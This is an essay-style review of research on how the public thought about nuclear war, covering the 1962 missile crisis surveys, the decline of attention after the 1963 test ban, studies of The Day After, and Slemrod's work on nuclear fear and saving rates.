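Asking people about nuclear war makes them think about it, and most will then agree that it is frightening. In a recent YouGov poll, for example, 46% of Americans thought a nuclear war within ten years was likely, and most said they were worried about experiencing one. To find out whether people think about nuclear war at other times, researchers have to see whether they bring it up themselves.

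NORC had interviewed people in two Illinois communities in March 1962, and it went back to 547 of them between 27 October and 4 November, as the missile crisis was ending. The share who said that the atomic bomb or fallout had been on their minds in the previous week had risen from about 28% to 65%. But when interviewers asked an open question about what had bothered people most that week, 41% mentioned Cuba, and Smith reports that only 2% of all the worries they named concerned survival in a war. Asked directly, 11.5% said they had changed something they did because of Cuba, and about 4% had done something related to safety. Fewer people had thought about death that week than in the spring, 29% compared with 37%.

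Smith concludes that the public was concerned but did not panic. His evidence is better than the recollections it contradicts, such as one man's memory of his parents moving his bed into their room in case it was their last night alive. But the timing of the interviews weakens it, because Kennedy and Khrushchev reached their agreement on 28 October, the second day of interviewing. Most respondents were probably describing a frightening week after they knew how it had ended. By then 45% thought the Cuban situation had made war less likely, and only 28% thought it had made war more likely.

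Unprompted concern was even rarer among students. *The Prospect of Nuclear War* (Thompson, 1992) describes two studies that used the Spontaneous Concern About Nuclear Threat Scale, which counts how many people raise the subject on their own. In 1965, 7.6% of American college students did so, and in 1986 a second team found 18.1%. The increase fits the revival of public concern in the 1980s, although the two groups of students may also have differed in other ways.

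Thompson gave the scale to 65 Canadian students and 33 soldiers in early 1990 and asked how likely they thought nuclear war was. Only 18.5% of the students and 9.1% of the soldiers mentioned nuclear war unprompted. Of the whole group, 4.5% considered it likely in the near future and 42.7% considered it likely in the distant future. It is not surprising that people who place a war that far off leave it out of a list of their current concerns.

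It is easy to read too much into people's silence about the bomb. Someone who does not mention nuclear war may be avoiding the thought or may, as Thompson notes, be busy raising a family. In 1986 the survey researchers Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick studied what open questions could show about the perceived threat of nuclear war. According to Thompson, they found that Americans did not regard it as more important than other major world problems. The wording of an open question also affects the answers. When Yeager, Larson and Krosnick later asked for the most important problem, people rarely mentioned global warming or the environment. Those were the most common answers when the question was about the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody did anything to stop it.

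The usual open question therefore favours troubles that people already have, such as unemployment, over disasters that may never come. It is a poor measure of how grave people think a nuclear war would be but a better guide to how often they think about one, which is closer to what Fiske means when she says the issue is not salient for most people.

### The activist and the survivalist

Two small, very different groups did think about nuclear war a great deal. Antinuclear activists reported thinking about it for several minutes a day, though the activists in these studies might have done no more than write to Congress and give some money. Survivalists built shelters, stored food and water, and planned how to evacuate their families. Fiske compares both groups with the average citizen, drawing heavily on work by the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw, who ran the Chicago survey.

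| | Average citizen | Antinuclear activist | Survivalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can citizens help to prevent nuclear war? | No | Yes | No |
| Can one survive it? | No | No | Yes |
| How often does it come to mind? | Seldom | Several minutes a day | Probably often |
| How much worry? | Little | Sometimes more than average | Little |
| What do they do? | Almost nothing | Write, give money, join groups | Prepare to survive |

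Activists campaigned because they thought that citizens could help to prevent a nuclear war, which they believed nobody could survive. Survivalists thought that war could not be prevented but that a prepared family could survive it, so they prepared. Most other people did not believe that either campaigning or preparing would help, and they did neither. Activists' opinions about nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's, so opinion alone cannot explain why they acted. They also had friends and relatives who approved, and many were active in other causes.

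These comparisons don't show that a sense of efficacy makes people act. Joining a campaign can also strengthen that sense, because new members meet others who are confident it will work and have a reason to agree with them. The surveys asked about beliefs and activity at the same time, so they don't show which came first. Survivalists also fit that explanation poorly, because they took more trouble over their own safety than almost anyone, yet tended to think they had little control over their lives in general.

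### Was it reasonable to do nothing?

Fiske defends the inactive majority mainly by arguing that one ordinary person's activity hardly makes a difference. She adds that some analysts think even public opinion as a whole rarely influences foreign policy. People who accepted both points would have no practical reason to write to a senator. If they also expected to die in any nuclear war, as 70% of people more or less did, they would have no reason to stock a cellar either. The defence is weaker for the 1950s, when far more people thought they might survive and so had some reason to prepare.

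The defence works for a citizen who cares only about her own safety, but one who also cares about strangers has a strong reason to campaign, even though she will almost certainly make no difference. Suppose a million people campaign for a year and reduce that year's risk of nuclear war from 1% to 0.9%. If a war would kill 100 million people, the campaign saves 100,000 lives on average, or a tenth of a life per campaigner, which is a very large benefit for a few evenings' work. But each campaigner's share of the reduction in her own risk of death is only about one in a billion, too small to justify even a trivial effort.

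The numbers are invented, and the argument depends on whether a freeze campaign would lower the risk at all. Many people in the Cold War thought that military strength kept the peace. Mueller found that those who expected war tended to be hawks, who thought military solutions wise, rather than doves. If a campaign were as likely to encourage Soviet aggression as to prevent a war, its expected benefit would be zero, and a thoughtful altruist might not join it. This is a better excuse for inaction than powerlessness, but most people who did not campaign could not use it. They told pollsters that they wanted a mutual freeze, so they presumably did not think that campaigning for one would bring war closer.

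Fiske (1987) makes a broader version of this argument in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*. Most people do little about any political issue, and Fiske sees a danger in insisting that they should treat this one differently. This convincingly explains much of their behaviour. It does less to justify it, because the number of lives at stake is a reason to treat nuclear war differently from a dispute over farm prices. Powerlessness can also be self-fulfilling. If 77% of the public want a freeze and each of them stays at home because one person cannot bring it about, each may be right, but together they give up whatever influence they might have had.

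### Does powerlessness excuse calm?

Fiske applies the same defence to people's lack of worry. Worry is unpleasant, and one of its main uses is to make people act against a danger. If they can do nothing, worrying only adds years of misery to the risk of dying, so a person who could choose her feelings would choose to be calm.

If people could do nothing about the danger of nuclear war, worrying would not have helped, but the danger could still have warranted worry. A passenger in a falling aircraft can't do anything about it either, and nobody thinks his terror is out of proportion. So a citizen who gave herself a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear war but worried little may still have been discounting the risk, even if it was sensible to do so.

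Powerlessness alone also doesn't explain why people were calm. If it were enough to quiet fear, cancer patients who cannot change their odds would be calm too, but Fiske does not expect them to be. Something else must partly explain the difference, perhaps how definite the threat seems or how soon it might arrive.

A better defence of calm is that the Pittsburgh figure of 1% a year is close to the American death rate from all causes, which was a little under 1% in 1983. Most people live with that risk without thinking about it every day, and they aren't considered numb. Nuclear war deserves more worry than one's own death at the same odds, because it would also kill most of the people one loves. How much more is a matter of judgment, and the surveys don't show that an occasional hour of fear was clearly too little. The defence is less persuasive for the 52% in the Gallup poll who put the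 chance of world war within ten years at 50% or more.

Some evidence suggests that people who feel powerless worry less. The altruistic fatalists reported little anxiety about a war they considered quite possible, while activists, who believed in their own influence, sometimes reported more worry than other people. *The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 116 adults, linked people's emotional response to how likely they thought war was and to whether they thought citizens could make it less likely. The paper advises caution because its participants were better educated than the general public.

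These findings are also compatible with psychic numbing. People may decide that nothing can be done because this belief lets them stop worrying. A single questionnaire cannot distinguish them from people who stopped worrying because they felt powerless. A researcher would learn more by giving calm people good evidence that campaigns had worked and then interviewing them again. Those who had felt powerless should accept the evidence and become more willing to act, while those who had been protecting themselves from fear should look for reasons to reject it.

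## How public attention fell after 1963 and returned in the 1980s

The 1963 treaty moved American, Soviet and British nuclear tests underground, so they no longer produced mushroom clouds that people could see in photographs. The superpowers went on building weapons, but ordinary people saw much less of them. The weapons became conspicuous again from about 1979, when NATO announced new missiles for Europe and American officials talked openly about fighting a nuclear war. Public concern fell after 1963 and rose after 1979, as we would expect if it depended mainly on how visible the weapons were rather than on the level of danger. But relations between the superpowers improved and worsened at about the same times, so it is hard to separate the effect of visibility from the effect of those relations.

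### The silence after the test ban

In the years before the treaty, Americans had constant reminders of the bomb. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, was turning up in wheat and milk. Schools held air-raid drills. In 1961 President Kennedy called on television for a national shelter programme, and his administration then distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) drew thousands to a rally in New York in May 1960. Women Strike for Peace, which began in 1961, soon brought 50,000 women out to protest in sixty cities.

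In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer (1984) describes how suddenly public attention faded. After 1963 American magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons, even though the number of weapons was rising. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in the spring of 1964 when only 25 turned up.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
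| American warheads | about 28,000 (1963) | about 24,000 (1980) |
| Soviet warheads | about 4,000 (1963) | about 30,000 (1980) |
| Both countries | about 32,000 (1963) | about 54,000 (1980) |
| Americans naming war as the most urgent national problem | 64% (1959) | 16% (1965) |

The American totals come from declassified records, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates. The American total fell a little, but the United States was also fitting its missiles with several warheads that could strike separate targets. By 1969 few Americans still mentioned nuclear war in polls. When Gallup asked people for the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% the danger of nuclear war. Answers to open questions like this one show what was on people's minds, not how dangerous they thought the weapons were.

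### Boyer's explanations

Boyer considers two popular explanations, psychic numbing and the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors on public opinion, and finds neither sufficient. Both operated throughout the Cold War, so they can't by themselves explain why Americans were alarmed in 1961 and quiet in 1967. A follower of Lifton could reply that people always wanted to avoid thinking about nuclear war, but that the news made this possible only after 1963. Boyer accepts something like this, but on that account the change in the news explains most of the decline in attention.

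Boyer offers five explanations of his own. The one most favorable to the public is that the risk of war seemed to have fallen. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed the test ban in 1968, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed in 1972. Boyer thinks much of this progress was only apparent. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, although the earlier period included a long pause in testing. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but not the growing power and accuracy of the weapons they carried. Even so, he grants that fear reasonably depends on how likely governments are to use their weapons as well as on how many they have, and that the thaw in relations gave the decline in fear "a certain rational basis".

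This defence is stronger than he makes it. Much of the alarm before 1963 was about fallout, which was already reaching people's food, and the treaty dealt with most of that problem. A mother who had marched because of strontium-90 in her children's milk had largely got what she wanted, so it was rational for her to stop marching.

Boyer also thinks the weapons lost their immediacy. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank observed in 1967 that people could not see, feel, taste or smell the missiles and so hardly thought about them. Memories of Hiroshima were fading, and new novels and films about nuclear war had become rare. The military gave its weapons names such as Hound Dog and Davy Crockett. This explanation comes closest to describing a psychological failing, because missiles are just as dangerous when people cannot see them.

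Enthusiasm for nuclear power may have had a similar effect. By 1973 the United States had 37 operating nuclear power plants, and officials were promising cheap electricity and medical wonders. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave a 1967 speech called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" in which he answered with a firm no and did not mention weapons. Anyone who felt better about missiles because of power plants was making a mistake. But Boyer's evidence is mostly about what officials and magazines told the public, and does not show that many people made that mistake.

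Nuclear strategy had meanwhile become harder to follow and more reassuring. Civilian experts at research institutes developed it using game theory and computer simulations, and few outsiders could join the debate. In 1967 Robert McNamara publicly explained the doctrine of deterrence, under which each side would keep enough weapons to destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither would dare to attack. If he was right, a larger arsenal did not necessarily mean greater danger, and people who believed him were trusting his argument rather than avoiding their fear. But the argument does not cover accidental war, and secrecy made that risk hard for them to judge.

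Finally, Vietnam took over the press's attention and the activists' time. At its July 1966 meeting, SANE's board listed disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons together as item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. Three years later SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the student left, sent organisers into poor neighbourhoods and found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race. The group's leaders also assumed that the government's experts were too rational to let a nuclear war happen.

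Activists with little free time could reasonably put Vietnam first, since that war was killing people every day. The physicist David Inglis objected in 1967 that this focus was getting in the way of preventing a far more devastating war. His objection applies more strongly to the movement as a whole, which left few people working on nuclear weapons, than to any individual activist.

The timing of the decline helps to narrow down these explanations. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, remarked on the change of mood in January 1964, more than a year before the major escalation in Vietnam, three years before McNamara's speech, and before the nuclear power programme had gained momentum. So the decline must have started with the apparent fall in risk, the loss of immediacy or both. The polls are stronger evidence for the fall in risk, because the share of Americans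 expecting a world war within five years had dropped to 24% by April 1963, before the treaty moved tests underground. Invisibility and Vietnam are more useful for explaining why public attention stayed low through a decade and a half of new weapons.

Some fear may have persisted even as public attention fell. When a power failure blacked out the north-eastern United States on the evening of 9 November 1965, many people concluded that a nuclear war had begun. Boyer treats this as scattered evidence of a buried fear. But people may equally have learned from years of drills to explain sudden darkness as a nuclear attack, and had no strong feelings about nuclear war until the lights went out.

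### Concern returns

Public attention began to return before Ronald Reagan became president. In 1978 Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, revived an almost dormant group called Physicians for Social Responsibility and began touring the United States, describing what a nuclear explosion would do to each town she spoke in. The following year NATO made its decision on the new missiles and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both superpowers stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, which became the platform of the freeze campaign. Campaigners brought hundreds of thousands of people to a rally in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved a freeze in most of the states that held a referendum on it.

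Remarks by officials in the new administration account for some of the campaign's success. T. K. Jones, a senior Pentagon official, told a reporter that everyone would make it through a nuclear war if there were enough shovels to go round. He said most Americans could survive by digging holes, covering them with doors and piling earth on top.

According to Fiske, public support for a mutual freeze had held firm since 1945, so campaigners did not have to persuade people that a freeze was a good idea. The movement gave supporters a simple demand and a place to sign. This fits the idea that salience and efficacy, rather than agreement, had been missing in the 1970s.

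The danger had probably risen too. Relations between the two governments were much worse, and some of the new missiles could reach Soviet territory within minutes, which left less time to check a false alarm. There were near misses in 1979 and 1983. But the Soviet arsenal had been growing since the 1960s, with little public alarm for most of that time, so the number of warheads cannot explain why people became worried when they did. Relations between the governments and what officials were prepared to say did change suddenly.

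Official statements about nuclear war are hard to interpret as evidence because they can affect both how much attention the subject gets and how dangerous the situation is. When a Pentagon official describes nuclear war as survivable, he puts the subject in the newspapers, but he also gives readers a reason to think that his government might be more willing to fight one. A citizen who became worried after reading Jones was responding to that information as well as to the vivid image of sheltering in a hole covered with doors.

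Publicity alone does not seem to have determined how likely people thought nuclear war was. The publicity peaked in the autumn of 1983. On 30 October the astronomer Carl Sagan published an article about "nuclear winter" in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. He and his colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from a large nuclear war could block most sunlight, lower temperatures to −25°C and kill crops far from any explosion. Three weeks later the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) reports that fears and predictions of an imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already declining by then.

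Expectations of war were also falling in autumn 1983, when Petrov's false alarm and Able Archer took place, but the public knew about neither. Powell thinks that more tangible worries, including unemployment and the economy, shaped how people responded to the bomb. This plausibly explains how often they thought about it, but Mueller found that unemployment had no measurable effect on expectations of war in the years he studied.

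### What *The Day After* changed

A television film can make nuclear war more visible without making it more likely, so it isolates the effect of visibility better than any change in policy. *The Day After* follows families, soldiers and doctors in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. Between 80 and 100 million people, more than a third of the country, watched it on 20 November 1983. Psychologists knew about the broadcast weeks in advance and ran dozens of studies.

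Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random national samples before and after the film *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not change. The one surprise was a shift in support towards President Reagan, whose officials had worried about the film for weeks. Interviewing so close to the broadcast kept other events from affecting the answers. But the "before" interviews followed weeks of publicity, so the comparison could measure only the film's additional effect that night.

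For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and interviewed the same people again afterwards. In the second interviews, people had nuclear war on their minds more, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and had less wish to survive it. Many of these changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched. The controversy around the film had evidently reached them too. Other studies found that people thought about nuclear war more if they had read about the film or discussed it with someone.

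In the studies that Fiske reviewed, people also became more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and the chances of rebuilding the country after a nuclear war. Young viewers and politically inexperienced viewers learned the most from the film. Its emotional effects lasted at least a couple of weeks, and the extra attention faded after several weeks.

Repeated studies of national, local and classroom samples, conducted from minutes to months after the broadcast, found no change in views on arms control or defence spending, although some commentators had expected the film to turn viewers into pacifists. One reason is that most people already supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for support to grow. The film also took no position on how to prevent a war, so viewers could see the destruction of Kansas City as a reason for either a stronger deterrent or a freeze, depending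 on what they already believed. The Reagan administration agreed with the campaigners that nuclear war would be horrible but disagreed about how to avoid one.

The studies conflict on whether the film changed people's sense that they could influence questions of war and peace. Fiske concluded that it did not, and that it did not change how likely they thought nuclear war was either. Schofield and Pavelchak later reported that both had changed, with people feeling less able to help prevent a war. Yet the same people were more likely than before to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. This is hard to reconcile with a simple theory in which action depends on feeling able to make a difference, unless people who felt less able still felt obliged to try.

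People can also say they intend to act and then not do so. Crossen and colleagues looked at calls and letters to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement. ABC reported about a thousand calls, roughly one for every 100,000 viewers. Some people called a toll-free number or contacted a group such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, but mostly to ask for information.

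Because the publicity reached nearly everyone, researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Some of the changes they recorded may have come from other news, such as the West German parliament's vote to accept the new American missiles two days after the broadcast. A smaller study from 1970 partly avoids this problem. Donald Granberg and Norman Faye, two sociologists at the University of Missouri, showed students *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a documentary about the victims of the two bombs. No national controversy surrounded the showing, yet the results were much the same. The students became more anxious and had less desire to survive a nuclear war, but their policy preferences did not change. So a film can produce these reactions without weeks of publicity, at least in students questioned straight afterwards. Boyer wonders whether the effect lasted any longer than the caution of drivers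 who slow down after passing an accident and speed up again a few miles later.

This evidence fits the view that people had been inattentive better than the view that they were hiding from their fear. Tens of millions of people chose to spend a Sunday evening watching a film about nuclear war, which people determined to avoid the subject would be unlikely to do. They thought about it more when something reminded them and less when the reminders stopped. Some evidence points the other way. A few viewers left the room during the attack, others described the film as numbing, and Schofield and Pavelchak found that people's feelings about nuclear war became more passive. The fading of attention doesn't favour either view, because both numb and forgetful people would have stopped thinking about the film by Christmas.

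### Does frightening people paralyse them?

Some campaigners had begun to doubt the value of fear before the broadcast. They called speeches like Caldicott's "bombing runs". Jane Wales, the director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, said in 1984 that the time for such speeches had passed. She had realised this when an audience member interrupted one to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

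By 1986 some of the movement's sympathisers had turned this complaint into a theory. They argued that most inactive people had gone numb because they found the threat unbearable, and were neither indifferent nor openly afraid. Hearing about each new horror numbed them further, and feeling powerless gave them a reason not to think about the subject. The sympathisers proposed lowering people's fear by giving them something to do. The first step should be easy and public, and it should seem likely to achieve something. Canvassers had noticed that people read a leaflet more readily after signing a petition than before, presumably because they now wanted reasons for having signed.

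Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, gives this theory mixed support. In a 1953 experiment, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave schoolchildren talks on brushing their teeth. The most frightening talk, which described oral cancer and similar horrors, worked less well than a much milder one. For years textbooks cited this result to teach that too much fear backfires. But later studies mostly failed to confirm it, and two reviews in the early 1980s found that more frightening messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour more.

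Nearly all of those studies were about topics such as smoking, seat belts and tetanus injections, and their audiences were not very frightened to begin with. Researchers could not ethically terrify people to see whether they froze. A few experiments did find that a mild message worked as well as a strong one with anxious audiences, and sometimes better. So the theory could still be right about people who are numb with fear, but nobody had shown that the average citizen was that frightened. Its supporters assumed this largely because people knew about the danger and did nothing, but that behaviour has other explanations.

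Their practical advice has better support than their diagnosis. The reviews found strong evidence that people are more willing to act when they think the recommended action will work, however frightened they are. A survey of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984, which Powell cites, also suggests that fear does not stop people from acting. Diamond and Bachman, who analysed it, distinguished "nuclear concern", or frequent worry about nuclear war, from "nuclear despair", the belief that annihilation is likely and that humanity will probably not survive, and found the two unrelated. Students who worried more took more interest in government and were more inclined to take part in politics, while those in despair took less interest and tended to feel worthless, though despair might either cause withdrawal or result from it.

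Sagan's article shows how hard the advice was to follow. *Parade* printed a box headed "Something You Can Do" beside his description of a dark and frozen planet, suggesting that readers write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell points out the mismatch between the worst catastrophe in human history and a pair of letters. The freeze campaign had done better in 1982 by making a demand that seemed achievable and offering many local ways to help. By 1985 many of its new members no longer believed that the campaign would succeed, and some had become inactive again.

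### After the Cold War

Attention to nuclear weapons fell again after 1991, but this time the arsenals shrank too. The Soviet Union had dissolved, and by 2017 three-quarters of the world's warheads were gone, so people had much better reason to pay less attention than they did in 1963. Kause and colleagues note that the perceived risk stayed lower for decades.

Public attention stayed low while arms control was breaking down. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2001. By 2020 it had also left the 1987 agreement that removed the missiles that set off the European protests of the 1980s, after accusing Russia of breaking it. In 2021 evidence emerged that China was enlarging its arsenal. According to Kause and colleagues, the perceived risk rose substantially only later, particularly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Moscow threatened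 to use nuclear weapons. As in the early 1980s, open threats raised concern after a slow deterioration had failed to, though they may have changed the danger itself as much as its visibility.

YouGov found that 46% of Americans think a nuclear war is likely within ten years. In 1991, 28% gave a similar answer to Gallup, but the comparison is rough because Gallup asked about a war involving the United States and YouGov asked about any nuclear war. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*, a questionnaire study and not a national poll, found that 45.5% of its participants thought the chances of a nuclear war in their lifetime were very high. About 42% said the possibility made them feel depressed.

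Researchers' interest rose and fell with the public's. Most of the 256 articles that Kause and colleagues mapped appeared either around the end of the Cold War or between 2020 and 2024. The early ones came largely from psychologists, teachers and health researchers, who studied children's fears, nuclear anxiety and numbing. The recent ones come mostly from political scientists, who study when the public would approve of using nuclear weapons. Researchers therefore know much less about how people have felt since 2022 than about how they felt in 1983. The research is also limited. Of the 483 authors, 84% contributed a single article, and only 57 of the articles used samples that represented the general population.

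In January 2023 Paul Ingram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, surveyed about 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. Few had heard much about nuclear winter, forty years after Sagan described it to tens of millions of readers in *Parade*. Ingram gave everyone fictional news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and asked how the West should respond. Half the participants first saw a graphic summary of what nuclear winter would do. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower among Americans who saw the summary than among those who did not, and 13% lower among the British.

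Ingram's result differs from the response to *The Day After*, which did not change viewers' policy preferences. Ingram's participants learned something new that bore directly on the decision they faced, which was that a nuclear winter could starve the country that retaliated. Viewers in 1983 already knew that nuclear war would be terrible, and the film did not show them which policy would prevent it. But Ingram measured opinions within minutes, and the experience of 1983 gives little reason to expect that people would still be thinking about the facts a few months later, when a real crisis might make them matter.

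## What people did with their money and their homes

Acting on a belief that war is likely can be expensive, unlike stating it to a pollster. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was in his late twenties when he joined the RAND Corporation in 1959. RAND was a research institute that advised the US Air Force on nuclear strategy. Ellsberg, who lived to 92, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he declined RAND's pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect.

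With an annual risk of 1%, a man of 28 had about a 69% chance of reaching 65 without a nuclear war, so a pension was well worth having. With an annual risk of 6.7%, or an even chance of war within ten years, he had only an 8% chance. Ellsberg acted like someone who believed the higher figure. If many other Americans did the same, we would expect them to have saved less, and economists have looked for signs of this in the saving figures.

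### Why fear of war should reduce saving

The economist Joel Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, worked out how the threat should affect someone who divides her income between spending now and saving for later. She already gives later spending less weight than present spending, at a yearly discount rate d. Slemrod adds a chance that a nuclear war will kill her. If that chance is p every year, she will be alive to spend her money after t years with probability (1 − p)^t. A dollar that she will have in t years is therefore worth this much to her now:

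[(1 − p) / (1 + d)]^t

The risk of war makes a person act as if she were less patient, even though her patience hasn't changed. If her discount rate is 3% and she puts the risk of war at 1% a year, she acts like someone with a discount rate of about 4%. If she puts the risk at 6.7% a year, she acts like someone with a discount rate of about 10.4%. A promise of $1,000 in thirty years is worth $412 to her if she sees no risk of war, $305 at a risk of 1% a year, and $51 at 6.7%.

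Someone who dies of an ordinary illness can't spend her savings, but her children can inherit them. In Slemrod's model, a nuclear war kills her heirs too, so she has no reason to save for them either.

How much she cuts her saving depends on how willing she is to live better now and worse later. In Slemrod's example, her life has two periods of about thirty years each. She earns four-fifths of her lifetime income in the first, and her savings double before the second. The table applies his formula to the two annual risks for two kinds of saver, one who shifts her spending readily and one who wants to spend at a steady level throughout her life.

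| Annual risk | Chance of 30 years without war | Saving rate, flexible saver | Saving rate, steady saver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 29% | 19% |
| 1% | 74% | 20% | 17% |
| 6.7% | 12.5% | −14% | 8% |

At the higher risk, the flexible saver borrows to spend 14% more than she earns, because the model lets her die in debt. Few lenders would allow this, and the other figures are only illustrations. But they show how drastically people should have changed their finances if they believed the most pessimistic answers they gave to pollsters. About half of Americans gave answers that pessimistic at the end of 1983. Yet private saving in the United States averaged 9.6% of income in the early 1980s, which looks more like the steady saver's rate than the flexible saver's.

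People could also respond to the threat in ways the model leaves out. Slemrod mentions that someone might plan to retire earlier or build a bomb shelter. Someone who expected to survive the war might even save more, though in gold or tinned food rather than in a bank.

The same reasoning applies to businesses and governments. Because a war would destroy buildings and machines, the risk of one should discourage projects that take decades to pay off more than those that pay off quickly. Soon after the Second World War, the physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, concluded that it was pointless to make anything new. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he remembers sitting in a New York restaurant and thinking about how much of the city a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would destroy. He thought people building a bridge or a new road were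 crazy, though forty years later he was glad they had gone ahead.

Feynman overstated his case even if the risk of nuclear war was high, because a bridge is useful from the day it opens. A bridge meant to last fifty years would provide, on average, about 39 years of use if the annual risk of war were 1%, and 13 years if it were 6.7%. At the higher risk, many bridges would not be worth building, but some still would.

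### American saving and the Doomsday Clock

To test his theory, Slemrod needed a yearly measure of how much Americans feared war. Pollsters had not asked the same question regularly enough, so he used the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has printed since 1947. The editors move the hands closer to midnight when they think the danger of nuclear war has grown. Between 1948 and 1979 the setting ranged from two minutes to midnight, for most of the 1950s, to twelve minutes in the mid-1960s and again in the early 1970s.

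Slemrod compared the Doomsday Clock with net private saving over those 32 years, allowing for income, wealth and unemployment. Households and firms together saved an average of 10.2% of their income. He estimated that they saved 1.7 percentage points less when the clock stood at two minutes to midnight than when it stood at twelve minutes.

He also tried a measure that combined the clock with the number of Soviet missiles and bombers, since a war in the 1970s would have killed far more Americans than one in the late 1940s. The effect was much larger with this measure. With the weapons of 1979, moving the clock from nine minutes to four would reduce the saving rate by 3.9 percentage points, more than a third of the average. Most of these results held up when he allowed for the age of the population, taxes and defence spending.

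An effect of 1.7 points is consistent with the theory, but so is almost any other effect of that order. Slemrod did not know how much people's estimates of the risk had varied, so he tried changes of 5, 10 and 20 percentage points in the chance of war within thirty years. His model predicts that saving should vary by 0.4 to 6.2 points, depending on which change he assumed and how flexible savers are.

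The bigger weakness is that the Doomsday Clock is a poor guide to what the public feared. Between March 1951 and August 1959 it moved closer to midnight, from three minutes to two, while the share of Americans expecting a world war within five years fell by three-quarters. By the Berlin crisis of 1961, when expectations of war rose again, the clock had moved back to seven minutes. The editors did not move it for the Cuban missile crisis. Informed and public opinion often moved in opposite directions on these dates, though Slemrod assumed they would rise and fall together.

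The editors also moved the clock only eight times in the 32 years, so Slemrod was in effect comparing a few long periods. Americans saved more in the mid-1960s, when the clock was far from midnight, but the economy was also booming. They saved less in the late 1970s, when the clock was closer, but inflation was high, and his equations did not account for it. The measure that includes Soviet weapons has a similar problem. The Soviet arsenal grew throughout the period, so the effect Slemrod attributes to it could come from any other gradual change in American life.

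Slemrod addressed part of this criticism in a later version of the study, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), by adding an index of how much the press wrote about nuclear war, which is closer to what ordinary people had on their minds. He again found that Americans saved less when the threat was more prominent, though he did not consider the evidence conclusive.

### Comparing twenty countries

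Slemrod then looked for the same pattern across countries. Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared saving in 20 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, between 1981 and 1984. Gallup's affiliates had asked people in each country to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. His measure of fear was the share of people with an opinion who put it at 50% or more. These are eight of the countries:

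| Country | Share putting the chance of world war at 50% or more | Net private saving rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Spain | 48.7% | 10.4% |
| Canada | 43.0% | 16.3% |
| Japan | 38.0% | 19.3% |
| Luxembourg | 36.4% | 34.5% |
| United Kingdom | 31.7% | 11.4% |
| Sweden | 30.3% | 9.5% |
| Greece | 18.2% | 18.9% |

The United States and Greece fit the theory well, while Sweden and Luxembourg fit it badly. Across all 20 countries, weighted equally, the correlation between fear and saving is only about −0.2. Slemrod gave more weight to countries with larger populations, because their averages should be more reliable, and adjusted for economic growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men still worked. He found that a 10% increase in the share of people expecting war went with a saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. Leaving out the United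 States made little difference. Weighting countries equally cut the estimate by about half, and he could no longer distinguish it from zero.

The 4.1 points look too large to be the effect of fear alone. Slemrod's "10 percent" means ten percentage points, such as a rise in the fearful share of the population from 30% to 40%. If only the newly fearful tenth changed their behaviour, and they had average incomes, each would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income to lower national saving by 4.1% of national income. Someone who had been saving 15% of her income would then have to spend 26% more than she earned, year after year.

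Slemrod could reply that fear probably rises among everyone at once. If ten more people in every hundred put the chance of war above 50%, many others may have moved from 10% to 20%, and they too would save a little less. This makes the result less absurd, but it still requires a very large change in opinion. In his two-period model, even with the most flexible savers, the whole population would have to raise its estimate of the chance of war within thirty years by about 13 points for saving to fall by 4.1 points. With the least flexible savers, the estimate would have to rise by about 54 points.

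Gallup's later results are also hard to reconcile with such a strong effect. By 1986 the share of Japanese who put the chance of war at 50% or more had fallen to 15%. Part of the drop may come from treating people with no opinion differently. But if the rest had the effect Slemrod estimated, Japan's saving rate should have risen by several points within a few years, and national saving rates seldom move that fast.

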